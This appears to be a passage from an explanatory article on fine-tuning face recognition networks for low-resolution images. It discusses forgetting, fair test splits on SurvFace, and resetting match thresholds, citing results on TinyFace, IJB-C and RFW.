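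Luevano and colleagues' results also show that training every weight on degraded pictures need not make a network forget how to recognise faces in good ones. The networks trained on faces shrunk to 56 or 28 pixels did slightly better on good pictures than the one trained on unshrunk faces, with a TAR on IJB-C of 94.4 and 94.1 per cent against 93.1, at an FAR of 0.01 per cent. The four million training photographs kept their full variety of people, which TinyFace's 7,804 training pictures cannot offer. The study did not include tuning on real small faces, so it doesn't show how many of them would be more useful than a large supply of artificial ones.

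### Designing a fair fine-tuning test

If a fine-tuned network is meant to work in new places, its training and test images should share no people, cameras or sites. SurvFace would allow this if researchers instead divided it by source, tuning on 16 of its 17 source datasets, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each source. Each source has its own people, so this would separate the people as well, and the spread of the 17 results would show how much the benefit varies from place to place. An operator who tunes a network only for cameras already installed can test on the same cameras, but should use images of different people, recorded later than the training images.

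Developers also need images of a third group of people for comparing settings. Narayan and colleagues compared update ranks from 2 to 128 by their accuracy on TinyFace, and seem to have used the same probes for the final result. The scores ranged only from 75.05 to 75.64 per cent, so picking the best rank can have inflated that result only slightly. But some of the improvements these papers report are no larger than this 0.59-point difference.

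The retest on good pictures has to be hard enough to reveal forgetting. After full tuning on TinyFace, Narayan and colleagues' network still scored 98.3 per cent on LFW, a loss of only 1.5 points. It lost more than 20 points on IJB-C at an FAR of 0.01 per cent, so a retest on LFW alone would have missed most of the forgetting.

The threshold also needs resetting, because tuning changes the embeddings and therefore the impostor scores. Luevano and colleagues set each network's threshold for an FAR of 1 per cent on IJB-C and applied it to RFW, a dataset for comparing accuracy between ethnic groups. For African faces at full resolution, the actual FAR was 0.74 per cent for the network trained on unshrunk pictures and 1.37 per cent for the 28-pixel version. When they shrank the test pictures to 14 pixels, every network rejected more than 90 per cent of genuine pairs.

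The impostor pictures used to set a new threshold should come from the target cameras and show people who appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the final test. Comparing one picture of each of 1,500 such people with every other gives about 1.1 million impostor pairs, enough for a rough check of an FAR of 0.1 per cent. If the system will use one threshold for everyone, the final test should apply it to both good and poor pictures.
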